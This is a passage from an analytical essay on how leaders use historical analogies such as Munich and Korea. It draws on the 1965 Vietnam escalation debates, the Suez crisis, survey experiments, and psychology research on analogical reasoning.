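Johnson joined the group at 11.30 a.m. and asked for alternatives. Ball soon asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid a confrontation, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that they might, but thought constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. McNamara added that if the Viet Cong stayed out of large battles, the South Vietnamese army would have a chance to secure more territory. He admitted that nobody knew what the Viet Cong would do when they faced 175,000 Americans.

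Johnson pressed both men on what would stop Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, from matching him if he put in 100,000 men. Wheeler saw a 50-50 chance that the North would send more troops, but said that it would be "foolhardy" for Ho to send a quarter of his forces south. He added that larger enemy formations would be easier to destroy. Johnson told Ball that he had pointed out the danger without proposing an alternative, and gave him the afternoon to come up with one.

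When the meeting resumed at 2.45, Ball began with Korea, showing Johnson a chart relating casualties in the war to American public opinion. According to the notes, support had "stabilized at 50%". Ball argued that a long war in Vietnam would produce the same loss of support, and that rising casualties would increase the pressure to strike at the "jugular" of North Vietnam, which would bring back the danger of Chinese entry. Others took Korea as a reason to intervene, but Ball was looking at what happened in the United States between 1950 and 1953 rather than at what happened to South Korea.

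Johnson took the military half of Ball's case seriously. He asked McNamara and Wheeler to consider whether Westerners could win in jungle and rice paddies without good intelligence. He was less willing to accept the proposed way out, which was to make demands that would lead the Saigon government to ask the Americans to leave. He asked whether other countries wouldn't call the United States "a paper tiger" if it broke the word of three presidents. Ball thought it would be worse for the mightiest power in the world to fail against guerrillas. He added that the European allies cared about American troops in Berlin, not those in Vietnam.

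Johnson then asked whether Ball was saying that "pulling out of Korea would be akin to pulling out of Vietnam". The United States still had two divisions in South Korea, so Johnson may have been testing whether Ball's reasoning would require him to abandon that country too. Bundy answered first, saying the two were "not analogous" because Korea had had a status quo and Vietnam would not. Ball said only that the cost in Vietnam would be higher.

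Bundy's reply damaged the case for intervention more than he seems to have noticed. The armistice of 1953 had left a settled border with an army on each side, which is largely why the defence of South Korea counted as a success. If Vietnam had nothing comparable, the Korean precedent gave less reason to expect that American troops could achieve a similar result. Nobody in the notes drew this conclusion. The discussion returned to how withdrawal would affect American credibility, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said that if the communist world learned that the Americans would not keep their commitment, "I don't know where they will stay their hand".

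Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, then made explicit the comparison Rusk had implied. According to the official notes, he said the threat of a third world war was greater if the United States did not go in, and added, "Similarity to our indolence at Munich." Khong's book gives the remark as a full and more emotional question: "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" Both versions go back to Valenti's notes. The official text reads like shorthand, and Khong's could be a fuller transcription or a later polishing of it. The meaning is the same in both, but Lodge's exact words are uncertain, so little can be concluded from their tone.

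Lodge did not explain how Ho Chi Minh resembled Hitler or how a communist victory in Saigon would lead to a world war. He went straight on to say that the Americans had great seaports in Vietnam and need not spend all their time in the jungle. The notes do not show anyone asking him to explain the comparison or challenging it, although the Korean and French comparisons both met at least some challenge that day.

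### Ball's forecast of war with China

Six months later, Ball made his most ambitious use of the Korean analogy, while Johnson was deciding whether to resume the bombing of North Vietnam that he had paused in December 1965. In his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Ball) to President Johnson* of late January 1966, Ball predicted that sustained bombing would "more than likely" lead to war with China, probably within six to nine months.

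Ball began with how the bombing campaign worked. Its supporters hoped to move Hanoi by threatening it with steadily rising losses, so they always needed a more important target to hit next. In eleven months the bombing had already moved closer to Hanoi and the Chinese border. Ball expected that without dramatic success in the South, frustration would push the Americans into mining Haiphong harbour and attacking fuel stores, power stations and airfields. If they destroyed the airfields, North Vietnamese pilots might fly from bases in China, and the Americans would have to decide whether to bomb those bases.

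Ball argued that there was a threshold somewhere along this path beyond which China would fight, and that the United States would learn where it was only "after the catastrophe". Many officials reasoned that if China had meant to enter the Vietnam War, it would have done so already. Ball countered that Washington had thought the same about Korea in October 1950, with apparently good reason. China had not helped North Korea finish off the defenders at Pusan, had not fortified the 38th parallel and had let Pyongyang fall. Yet Chinese troops crossed the Yalu on 14 October, by Ball's dates, and launched a massive counterattack on 26 November. He also quoted an account of General MacArthur assuring Truman that there was "very little chance" of Chinese entry when more than 100,000 Chinese soldiers were already in North Korea.

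Johnson read the memorandum and resumed the bombing at the end of the month. Over the next eighteen months American aircraft attacked North Vietnam's fuel depots, power stations and airfields, and in 1972 they mined Haiphong. China never entered the war as it had in Korea.

Korea was good evidence for Ball's point that several months of Chinese inaction did not prove China would stay out. But it was not enough to show that Chinese entry was likely, let alone within nine months. In 1950 an army had been marching towards China's border and was about to eliminate a friendly state, whereas Johnson was bombing North Vietnam without invading it. Ball himself quoted a more accurate forecast by American intelligence analysts, who had written that China would probably answer heavier air attacks with engineers, supply troops and possibly anti-aircraft units. China sent more than 300,000 such troops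 between 1965 and the end of the decade.

### Later events

Bundy had discounted the similarity to the French war that proved most important, which was how a long and costly war wore down support at home. In August 1965 about a quarter of Americans told Gallup that sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, and by August 1968 more than half did. Nearly 17,000 Americans died in 1968 alone, so the United States no longer had the advantage of fighting on a smaller scale than the French. The last American troops left in March 1973 under an agreement that allowed North Vietnamese forces to remain in the South, and Saigon fell two years later. The similarity in terrain and tactics proved much less important. Bundy had been right that the Americans could avoid a battlefield defeat like the French one. When North Vietnamese troops besieged the Marine base at Khe Sanh in 1968, in circumstances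 that reminded many people of Dien Bien Phu, American air power kept the garrison supplied and it held.

Ball's Korean chart also proved a fairly good guide to public opinion, though not to policy. Support for the war fell as casualties rose, but in March 1968 Johnson responded by restricting the bombing and seeking talks rather than escalating sharply.

Ball's list of differences between Vietnam and Korea described the start of the war better than its end. As he had said, the Viet Cong's local support and the weakness of the Saigon government made the early fighting quite unlike Korea. But in 1972 and again in 1975 North Vietnam sent regular divisions with tanks into the South, and the second offensive ended the war. By then the comparison with the invasion of South Korea fitted much better, though South Vietnam, unlike South Korea, no longer had American forces defending it.

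The forecast that officials drew from Munich was the least accurate. Laos and Cambodia also came under communist rule in 1975, but Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia did not, and no world war followed. At the end of 1978 communist Vietnam invaded communist Cambodia, and China attacked Vietnam a few weeks later. These conflicts are hard to reconcile with the idea of a single aggressor moving from one victim to the next. Some defenders of the American war reply that ten years of fighting gave the neighbouring countries time to become stronger. They may be right, since what happened after Saigon fell in 1975 doesn't show what would have happened if it had fallen in 1965.

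### Bad reasoning and bad outcomes

None of this proves that Johnson's advisers reasoned badly. A careful decision can still turn out disastrously, so a fair judgement has to rest on what they knew in July 1965 and what they did with it. Gelb and Betts (1979) found in *The Irony of Vietnam* that officials knew the costs both of acting and of doing nothing, contrary to the common view that the United States had stumbled into a quagmire. The notes of 21 July partly support them. Johnson asked about most of the things that later went wrong, including whether Ho would match American reinforcements and how the United States could fight alongside a government that "changes every month". McNamara expected the South Vietnamese prime minister to fall soon, and nobody promised a quick victory.

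The faults in their reasoning were narrower and visible at the time. Bundy matched the wrong stages of the two wars. He said Korea was not analogous but did not ask what this meant for the plan he supported. No one examined Lodge's claim about Munich, although it concerned the largest danger anyone mentioned that day. These would have been mistakes even if South Vietnam had survived.

The same standard should apply to Ball, whose reputation rests largely on having been right. His argument that a long war would drain public support was strong. His claim about white soldiers was weaker, because British-led forces had defeated a communist insurgency in the jungles of Malaya by 1960. He could fairly answer that the insurgents there came mostly from an ethnic Chinese minority, which made them easier to isolate from the rest of the population, but he needed to say so in his memorandum. He was also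 wrong to predict a war with China.

That failed prediction also leaves the most important lesson of Korea in doubt. Moyar argues in *Triumph Forsaken* that Johnson had aggressive options that could have kept South Vietnam fighting without a massive American army, and that he ruled them out because of faulty assumptions and poor intelligence. If so, officials who feared another Chinese intervention were too cautious. But China may have stayed out because Johnson did not invade the North. The number of Chinese troops already working there suggests that Beijing cared about the North's survival, and the failure of the restrained policy does not show that a bolder one would have been safe.

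## Whether analogies shape decisions or only justify them

Khong's account of 1965 assumes that what officials believed about Korea and Munich affected what they did. A sceptic would say that it only affected how they explained themselves. The sceptic's argument goes like this:

1. Leaders choose policies on grounds of power, domestic politics or ideology.
2. History offers a parallel for almost any choice.
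3. So leaders choose first and add the analogy afterwards, to persuade other people.

The premises as stated show only that a leader could add an analogy afterwards, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If the first premise means that leaders choose solely on those grounds, it assumes the sceptic's conclusion. If it means mainly on those grounds, an analogy might still affect how leaders understand their interests or which of several acceptable options they pick. The dispute therefore depends on evidence about particular decisions.

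### Power, politics and ideology

Containment, the American policy of stopping communism from spreading to new countries, is the most obvious rival explanation for American decisions on Vietnam. It explains well why President Johnson did not want to leave, but it explains less about why he chose one option over another, because sending troops, mobilising the reserves and bombing the North heavily were all ways of containing communism. The policy also left open which countries were worth a war, since Eisenhower believed in containment and still let Dien Bien Phu fall.

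Domestic politics is a more serious rival explanation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices* ties Johnson's decision of July 1965 to the bills he was trying to pass. His rent subsidy for needy families had barely survived on 30 June. The voting rights bill and the bill creating Medicare, the health insurance scheme for the elderly, were due for final negotiations between the House and Senate at the end of July. Calling up the reserves would have meant asking Congress for large sums at the same time. This explains Johnson's quiet escalation at least as well as the Korean analogy does. It explains his limits on the bombing of North Vietnam less well, since many hawks in Congress wanted them lifted. Fear of another Chinese intervention accounts for those limits more directly.

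Johnson's political calculations also relied on a historical analogy, to the domestic politics that followed the communist takeover of China in 1949. He later told his biographer Doris Kearns that Truman and Acheson had lost their effectiveness once the communists took over, and that he had expected the loss of Vietnam to do far more damage. Evidence that Johnson was worrying about Congress therefore doesn't show that he had stopped reasoning from the past.

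*Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (Logevall, 2004) describes a body of work that treats Johnson's escalation of the war as practically inevitable, given how allies, political rivals and voters would have reacted to a negotiated withdrawal. Gavan Duffy's *Give Structure Its Due* (2002) similarly criticises Khong for putting too much weight on how individuals interpreted events and too little on the constraints they worked under. Khong replied in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* that Duffy had misread his assumptions and had not shown how individuals and constraints shape each other. Duffy objected in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions* (2003) that this defence still treated the two as separate.

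Duffy has a point, because a constraint can work by making some comparisons respectable and others almost impossible to voice. But Johnson still had some choice. Ball and Mansfield both thought he could avoid a larger war, and even if he could not leave Vietnam, he had to decide how to fight there.

Like containment, ideology does not explain why Ball, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, all anti-communists who had served Kennedy, gave Johnson different advice.

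### A parallel for any choice

Schuman and Rieger (1992), in *Historical analogies, generational effects, and attitudes toward war*, observe that the debate over fighting Iraq turned largely on whether the Second World War or Vietnam was the more relevant analogy. But when Congress voted in January 1991, senators divided mostly by party. All but two Republicans voted to authorise force, and all but ten Democrats voted against. The two parties are unlikely to have reached opposite conclusions by studying the 1930s independently. Many members of Congress probably used analogies to justify positions they already held.

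If leaders chose analogies only to justify their policies, they would have no reason to raise inconvenient ones in private, as Johnson did in a telephone call to McGeorge Bundy on 27 May 1964, nine months before the sustained bombing of North Vietnam began. He said that it looked as if they were "getting into another Korea", that he expected the Chinese to come in, and that he did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for. He was not defending a policy in that conversation, and the comparison made him less willing to fight. He went to war anyway, so the analogy did not decide the matter, but it is hard to explain as a justification added after the decision.

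### Khong's evidence

To show that analogies influenced the decisions of 1965, Khong had to find out what officials were thinking before they chose. He interviewed officials, separated their private remarks from their public ones, and used two methods that Alexander George had developed for studying individual decisions.

In the first method, the congruence procedure, a researcher works out what an official who believed the analogy would conclude, lists the options available at the time, and checks whether the analogy supports the chosen option and counts against the others. For example, the Korean analogy counts against two of the working group's three options in November 1964: carrying on as before, because the South would fall, and bombing hard and fast, because China might intervene. That leaves gradual bombing, which Johnson approved.

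A match between an analogy and a decision shows only that the analogy *could* have guided the decision, because another belief might have led to the same choice. Several of the officials who favoured gradual bombing of North Vietnam had worked with Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, when he started with a blockade, held heavier measures in reserve and saw Khrushchev back down. That success would also have given them a reason to raise the pressure in steps.

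The second method, process tracing, is meant to deal with this problem. The researcher follows memoranda and meetings in order to see how an idea might have affected the outcome, checking whether anyone mentioned the analogy before the decision, used it to reject an option, or changed his mind because of it. For 1965, the record has better evidence on the first two questions than on the third. Officials cited Korea before both decisions and used it to argue about China, but they rarely said that a comparison had changed their view.

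Khong's case is strongest where the two methods agree, as they do on the limits on the war against North Vietnam. The Korean analogy implied restraint, officials connected restraint with China's intervention in Korea, and Johnson limited the bombing. Neither containment nor domestic politics fits that sequence as closely.

Even so, his methods can't rule out several other possibilities:

- A prior belief may have produced both the analogy and the policy. An official who was already a hawk might have found Munich convincing for that reason.
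- Private talk can be persuasion too. When Lodge brought up Munich in July 1965, he was trying to convince the president.
- Officials may have left their least respectable motives out of the record. Few people would tell a note-taker that they were sending men to war to protect a housing bill.
- Khong's interviewees were recalling events from some twenty years before, and they knew how the war had ended.

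The third of these seems the most damaging, because even a complete set of minutes could overstate the role of history. The best protection is to look for cases where the analogy and the suspected motive would lead to different decisions.

### Suez, 1956

Sceptics who think analogies only justify decisions can cite the Suez crisis, in which two allied leaders remembered the same decade and made opposite choices. On 26 July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. Its main shareholders were the British government and French investors. The Strategist points out that Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, knew the 1930s first hand. He had resigned as foreign secretary in February 1938 over Chamberlain's approach to Mussolini.

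Eden used that experience to try to win over Eisenhower. In a letter quoted in *Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015), he recalled that Hitler had established himself through carefully planned moves that most people in Western Europe excused. He called the seizure of the canal "the opening gambit in a planned campaign" to drive Western influence out of the Arab countries. He answered the objection that it might be better to wait until Nasser's intentions were clear by saying that the same argument had prevailed in 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland.

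Eisenhower wrote back on 8 September that Eden was making Nasser a much more important figure than he was. He thought an attack would turn the Arab world against the West and that slower methods would work better, but he did not dispute that Nasser had bad intentions. He disagreed with Eden mainly on three of the six diagnostic tasks: the stakes, the response and the dangers.

Eisenhower had used the same history two years before, in April 1954, when he wanted Britain to join a coalition to resist the communists in Indochina. He wrote to Winston Churchill, then prime minister, that their countries had failed to stop Hirohito, Mussolini and Hitler because they did not act together and in time. Churchill's government, with Eden as foreign secretary, declined.

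So each man invoked the 1930s when he wanted joint action and was unmoved when the other did. Historians Against the War's *The Munich Analogy and the Persian Gulf War* raises the same suspicion about American presidents in general, noting that they avoided invoking Munich when they saw a greater risk of war with the Soviet Union or China, as Eisenhower did over both Suez and the Hungarian uprising that autumn. Britain also had much more at stake in the canal than the United States did, and Eisenhower was running for re-election as a man of peace. Eden's ministers needed a broader argument than the legal one, which they recognised on 27 July was weak because Nasser had offered to compensate the shareholders.

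Still, two facts suggest that Eden did not use the comparison only to persuade others. Evelyn Shuckburgh, a Foreign Office official, recorded in his diary that Eden was comparing Nasser with Mussolini in March 1956, months before the nationalisation, when Eden had no response to it to justify. Eden also did not relax when the threat to shipping receded. Most of the foreign pilots who guided ships through the canal walked out in September, but the Egyptians kept the traffic moving. In mid-October Egypt accepted a set of principles for running the canal at the United Nations. If Eden had cared only about the passage of ships, he would have had less reason to fight in October than in July. Yet that month he secretly agreed with France and Israel to attack. This makes sense if he saw the seizure of the canal as Nasser's first move and Nasser himself as the danger, but also if he was defending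 Britain's standing in the Middle East. The evidence that the analogy shaped his decision is therefore good but not conclusive.

Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the British opposition, told the House of Commons on 2 August that Nasser was behaving exactly as Mussolini and Hitler had before the war, but he opposed using force without the backing of the United Nations. His comparison is hard to explain if analogies only justify decisions, because he had no invasion to justify. But the comparison alone cannot explain the invasion either, since Gaitskell accepted it without accepting Eden's response.

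### Ideology after 2001

Mumford thinks the balance has shifted towards justification. He argues that since the beginning of the "War on Terror", politicians have increasingly chosen analogies because they fit an ideology. He proposes adding a seventh function to Khong's six, which is to provide "ideologically informed rationales". In Mumford's account, politicians now start with a schema, or abstract rule, and use it to choose the analogy. For example, someone who already divides the world into free countries and their enemies will look for a past enemy of freedom, usually Hitler.

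Mumford's main example is George W. Bush, who in December 2001 called terrorists "the heirs to fascism" and said they could not be appeased. In August 2007 Bush grouped al-Qaeda with the Nazis, imperial Japan and the Soviet communists. Mumford finds the same habit among Bush's opponents, who likened Iraq to Vietnam to discredit the war, and among commentators who greeted the Arab uprisings of 2011 as another 1989.

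These examples show that analogies often served ideology after 2001, but not that they did so more than before. Mumford does not count analogies from the two periods, and he concedes that Eden did something similar in 1956. Truman's 1950 speeches look no less ideological than Bush's.

Some of Mumford's own evidence also suggests that officials were using analogies to think. He cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of a National Security Council meeting on 12 September 2001, where Bush was frustrated that everyone had the Gulf War in mind. Bush thought Vietnam was the better reference because he wanted to prepare the public for a long war. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, pressed for relentless bombing because pauses "smacked of Vietnam". Both men were drawing on a past failure as they planned a campaign, though Bush was also planning how to present it. Tony Blair, Britain's prime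 minister at the time, wrote in his memoirs that in office he had been careful not to conflate Saddam Hussein with Hitler, but that he did see a parallel in how people responded to a rising extremist ideology. If he already believed that in 2003, he was keeping part of an analogy to himself, which is the opposite of what the sceptic expects.

Mumford's more useful idea is that analogies help people think only if those people are open to analogies that might dissuade them. By that standard, Johnson did fairly well in 1964, when he worried about another Korea. Eden did badly, since there is little sign that he looked for a comparison that might have given him reason to be patient.

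### Experiments on the public

The sceptic's conclusion also assumes that analogies persuade people, since leaders would otherwise gain little by adding them. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, tested this assumption in three online survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 and the president's response to it. In the basic comparison, everyone in a given crisis read about the same response, but some read a version in which the president also justified it with a historical analogy.

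| Study | Crisis | President's response | Analogy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (1,166 people) | China invades Taiwan | Strong military response | Munich |
| 1 | China builds a military base in Panama | Naval blockade | Cuban missile crisis |
| 2 (1,809 people) | Mass killing of the Rohingya minority in Myanmar | Military intervention | Bosnian War |
| 2 | Nuclear crisis with Iran | Limited strike on nuclear sites | Vietnam or the Philippine–American War |
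| 3 (1,469 people) | China invades Taiwan | Strong military response | Munich |

On average, the analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect held among Democrats and Republicans, and among hawks and doves. In the Iran scenario, however, neither analogy had a statistically significant effect. The president used Vietnam and the Philippines to argue against overthrowing the Iranian government, an argument that did not directly support the limited strike he had chosen. Blair and colleagues think this probably explains the result, though they did not test it separately. They had also expected analogies with past failures to work better than analogies with successes, but they found no evidence of a difference when they tried both versions of the Bosnian comparison.

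They then looked at four ways an analogy might persuade. The analogy raised the share of people who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points, the share who thought its benefits outweighed its costs by 5.8 points, and the share who saw a moral obligation to intervene by 4.6 points. These correspond roughly to the three tasks in Khong's list that deal with judging options. The largest effect, 14.2 points, was on how people saw the president's own qualities, such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history, which are not on Khong's list.

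This may have little to do with history. In the basic comparison, the other president gave no reason, and almost any sensible reason might have made him look more competent. The third study therefore added a president who relied on his gut and another who cited experts from the Defense and State Departments. Both said that China had expansionist goals and that letting it take Taiwan would encourage further conquests. The analogy did better than the gut feeling but did not differ detectably from the experts. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 370 people, and the study could easily have missed a gap of five points. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026), keeps these conclusions and adds that the other justifications work through similar mechanisms.

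Blair and colleagues acknowledge that earlier evidence pointed, on balance, to historical analogies having little or no effect on people's views, though much of it came from domestic policy. In Chile, for instance, comparing police violence with repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet raised support for police reform only among people already inclined to favour it.

More recently, Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes*, showed people in four countries excerpts from real speeches by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. He had tailored the comparison to each audience: the Second World War for Britain, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the United States, and the Holocaust for Germany and Israel. The excerpts stirred emotions in all four countries, but they raised support for aiding Ukraine only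 in Israel, where people thought their country was doing too little.

The two sets of results are compatible. Zelensky was a foreign leader speaking about a war on which many people already had opinions. The American participants read about a fictional crisis in which no opponent answered the president with a different analogy. The 7.4-point gain probably overstates what a president would get in a real debate like the one in 1991.

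The experiments support part of the sceptic's case. A president can gain something by citing history, so he has a reason to do it whether or not history influenced him. His speeches are therefore poor evidence of how he decided. But if citing experts works about as well, persuasion alone does not explain why leaders cite the past so often. They may overestimate how well analogies persuade or, as Khong's work suggests, they may be telling the public what convinced them.

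### When an analogy does both

An analogy can convince a leader and then help him sell the policy. Analogies to the 1930s probably did both for Truman and Eden, so finding the comparison in a speech doesn't show that it had no influence on the decision.

Believing an analogy while citing it in public is also riskier than doing either alone. A leader who cites Munich only for effect can still assess the situation by other means, but one who believes the comparison may take public approval as a sign that he is right. The experiments suggest that much of this approval comes from his having given a reason. Repeating the comparison in public also makes it harder for him to change course. On 8 August 1956, Eden said in a broadcast to the British people that this was how fascist governments behaved and that they all remembered the consequences of giving in. After that, he could hardly accept a compromise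 over the canal in October without seeming to make the kind of concession he had resigned over in 1938. An adviser who doubted that Nasser was another Hitler or Mussolini would have had a better chance of changing the policy before the broadcast.

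## How a past case comes to mind under pressure

Eden was comparing Nasser with Mussolini by March 1956, at least five months before his August broadcast. Psychologists divide the reasoning behind such a comparison into three steps. A person first recalls a source case, then maps it onto the present case by deciding which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, and finally infers something about the present case from what happened in the source. People may also check the inference, but they often don't.

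Surface similarity is likeness in visible features such as place, actors or names, while structural similarity is likeness in the causal relations that produced the outcome. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, conclude from earlier experiments that recall depends heavily on surface similarity, but that people who already have a past case in front of them mostly compare causes. Each kind of similarity has some influence at both steps. But if this division is roughly right, a leader can reason carefully about a case that came to mind mainly because of its surface similarity to the current crisis.

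### Mapping a fortress onto a tumour

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory is an influential account of the second and third steps. It holds that people match relations, such as "A attacks B" or "C prevents D", more than the things those relations connect. Gentner and Markman (1997), in *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity*, argue that people use the same process in ordinary judgements of likeness. Each element should have only one counterpart, and if two relations match, the things they connect should match too. People also prefer to match whole chains of cause and effect over isolated resemblances. When part of the matched chain appears in the past case but not the present one, they guess that it applies to the present case too. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls this guess a candidate inference.

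Two stories from *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) serve as an example. In the first, a doctor has a ray that can destroy a patient's stomach tumour, but at full strength it would also destroy the healthy tissue it passes through. In the second, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it are mined so that only small groups can pass safely.

| Source: the fortress | Present case: the tumour |
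| --- | --- |
| The general wants to capture the fortress | The doctor wants to destroy the tumour |
| Capturing it takes the whole army | Destroying it takes high-intensity rays |
| Mines prevent the whole army from using one road | The risk to healthy tissue rules out a strong ray along one path |
| Small groups converge on the fortress by different roads | *Inference:* weak rays converge on the tumour from different directions |

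The stories don't match exactly, because the army would be harmed by the mines, whereas the ray would harm the patient. The analogy still works because the solution depends only on the fact that full force cannot travel by a single route, which is true in both stories.

The two bridge closures in the earlier example had the opposite problem, since they looked alike but did not share the cause that had let mediation work. The Munich analogy for Ukraine has a similar gap. The Strategist points out that anyone who draws it treats Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons as unimportant. This difference is structural because the usual lesson of 1938 assumes that resisting early would have been less destructive than resisting late. Against a nuclear power, early resistance could be the more dangerous choice.

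### Missing a useful case

People often fail to notice a useful analogy even when the source case is fresh in their memory. Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorise three stories, the second of which was the fortress story, and then gave them the tumour problem. They told 12 of the students that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 (92 percent) found the converging-rays solution. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 (20 percent) found it. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said it had not occurred to them to use the stories, so perhaps only one student noticed the analogy unaided. The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well.

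Leaving out the two irrelevant stories may have helped a little. In another experiment, 43 percent of 37 students solved the problem before they got a hint, and 76 percent had solved it by the end.

Another result bears more directly on decision templates. In one version of the story, the general sent his men down the different roads for a parade rather than an attack, so his problem no longer had much in common with the doctor's. Even so, 49 percent of the students who read it proposed converging rays, compared with 76 percent of those who read the original story and 8 percent of those who read no story. Many people can apparently take a solution from a source case even when it solved a different kind of problem.

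That did no harm here, because the solution happened to work. But Gick and Holyoak also asked 45 students to devise their own ways of capturing the fortress before they tried the tumour problem. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 went on to suggest spreading the ray treatment out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. Spreading out the treatment doesn't solve the problem, since the rays still affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. The students may not have believed in this idea, since they had instructions to write down every idea, including ones they later rejected, but the analogy still suggested a remedy that fails.

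### Boxcars and small boats

If recall depends on surface features, irrelevant details should be able to change the advice people give. Gilovich (1981) tested this in *Seeing the past in the present* with 42 political science undergraduates, who recommended an American response to an imaginary crisis in which a dictatorship threatened a small democracy. The crisis was essentially the same in each version, but incidental details varied. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials gave their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the version that recalled the Second World War favoured more forceful intervention.

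Neither the boxcars nor the name of the hall had any bearing on whether intervention would succeed. But the experiment was small, and the students had only a short text to read. A real crisis generates far more information, which might make any stray detail less influential, but it also gives people far more details that could remind them of a past case.

### Who is George Bush?

In the Gulf crisis nobody had to search their memory for the 1930s, because the American news media were full of the comparison. This allowed Spellman and Holyoak to study mapping separately from recall. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the war began, they asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that Saddam Hussein was analogous to Hitler. The students then had to name the closest Second World War counterparts of Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and President Bush.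 Of the 122 who tried, many could not supply a counterpart for Bush. The main analysis covers 42 who gave usable answers:

| | United States matched to itself in the 1940s | United States matched to Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bush matched to Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched to Churchill | 6 | 13 |

In total, 34 of the 42 (81 percent) kept the leader and his country together. The match students chose for the United States also affected their other matches. Among students who matched the United States to its earlier self and found a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, half chose Britain. Among those who had already matched the United States to Britain, none chose Britain for Saudi Arabia and most chose France.

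In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but emphasising different people and countries. Students who read the history that stressed Roosevelt and America made 11 matches to that pair and 1 to Churchill and Britain. Those who read the one that stressed Churchill and Britain made 11 matches to that pair and 2 to Roosevelt and America. The other two histories were meant to separate the leaders from their countries, for example by stressing Churchill's leadership and American supplies, but 86 percent of their readers who gave clear answers still kept leader and country together.

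People match the roles in a past event to the present as a connected set, and a few paragraphs of true history can change which set they choose. The choice matters for policy because the roles imply different behaviour. Britain declared war two days after Germany invaded Poland, while the United States supplied arms and did not fight until Japan attacked it. An American who accepted that Saddam was Hitler could therefore have found a precedent either for going to war at once or for helping others to fight.

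Spellman and Holyoak come close to claiming that the United States "went to war over an analogy". Their experiments can't support that claim, because the students were told to assume the analogy and were not asked whether the country should fight.

### The events leaders remember

A president could draw on thousands of past events but tends to use only a few. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis tried to explain which events leaders use. Mumford lists three of Jervis's factors: events the leader experienced first-hand, events that marked the leader's generation as it became politically aware, and the last war. A fourth factor is whether the event had important consequences for the leader's country.

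The first two factors help explain why the Munich analogy lasted so long. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, notes that Truman invoked Munich's lessons over Korea, Eden over Suez, and Kennedy over the Cuban missile crisis. All three were already adults when the Munich agreement was signed in 1938.

For most American officials in 1965, these factors brought Korea to mind more readily than Dien Bien Phu. Korea was the most recent American war, tens of thousands of Americans had died in it, and Johnson had been in the Senate at the time. Dien Bien Phu was a French defeat. Ball, who had worked in Paris, was the exception and kept bringing it up. These factors had little to do with which war's causes more closely resembled Vietnam's.

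Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How to Learn Lessons from History* (2001) argues that people judge international politics by their formative adult experience and the most recent event that seems comparable, which is "a very small historical sample". The event they think of can change within a single crisis, as it did for George H. W. Bush when the problem shifted from whether to fight Iraq to when to stop. Munich had influenced his decision to confront Iraq, but by 25 February 1991 Iraqi units appeared to be leaving Kuwait and he was thinking about how to finish the war. In a diary entry quoted by the historian William Inboden, he wrote that he did not want "another draw, another Vietnam, a sloppy ending".

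One intervention can also supply the analogy for the next. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy*, analogies with the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s. The Balkans then influenced the response to Libya in 2011, and Libya influenced the Obama administration's approach to Syria.

The link from the Balkans to Libya is easy to understand. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica, a town the United Nations had declared a safe area. NATO began a bombing campaign at the end of August, and the warring parties agreed on peace terms in November. When Muammar Gaddafi's troops closed in on the rebel city of Benghazi in March 2011, people who remembered Bosnia could foresee another massacre and recall that bombing had worked there.

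But bombing was only part of what had ended the Bosnian war. Croatian and Bosnian government troops were already winning back territory, and a NATO-led force of about 60,000 moved in afterwards to enforce the agreement. In Libya, air strikes helped the rebels overthrow Gaddafi, but no comparable force followed, and rival militias were soon fighting over the country. Libya then became an argument against intervening in Syria. The institute's essay asserts these links without tracing them through the records of particular decisions, and President Obama had other reasons for caution over Syria, including the Iraq war. The links are plausible, but they shouldn't be taken as a full explanation of any of the three decisions.

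### Why an accepted analogy is hard to dislodge

Jervis argued that decision-makers tend to fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, which largely determine what they notice. An analogy makes this easy because it can often explain opposite events. In October 1956, someone who saw Nasser as another Mussolini could treat Egypt's acceptance of principles for running the canal as a pause before the next move, and would have seen a refusal as defiance.

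People who have a good analogy also think of fewer other solutions. In the experiment with the parade, Gick and Holyoak counted the solutions students offered besides converging rays. Those who had read the original fortress story offered an average of 1.17, while those who had read no story offered 2.12. Only 2 percent of the fortress group thought of protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 percent of the students without a story. A student in an earlier experiment said he liked his first solution so much that "it's hard to come up with any others".

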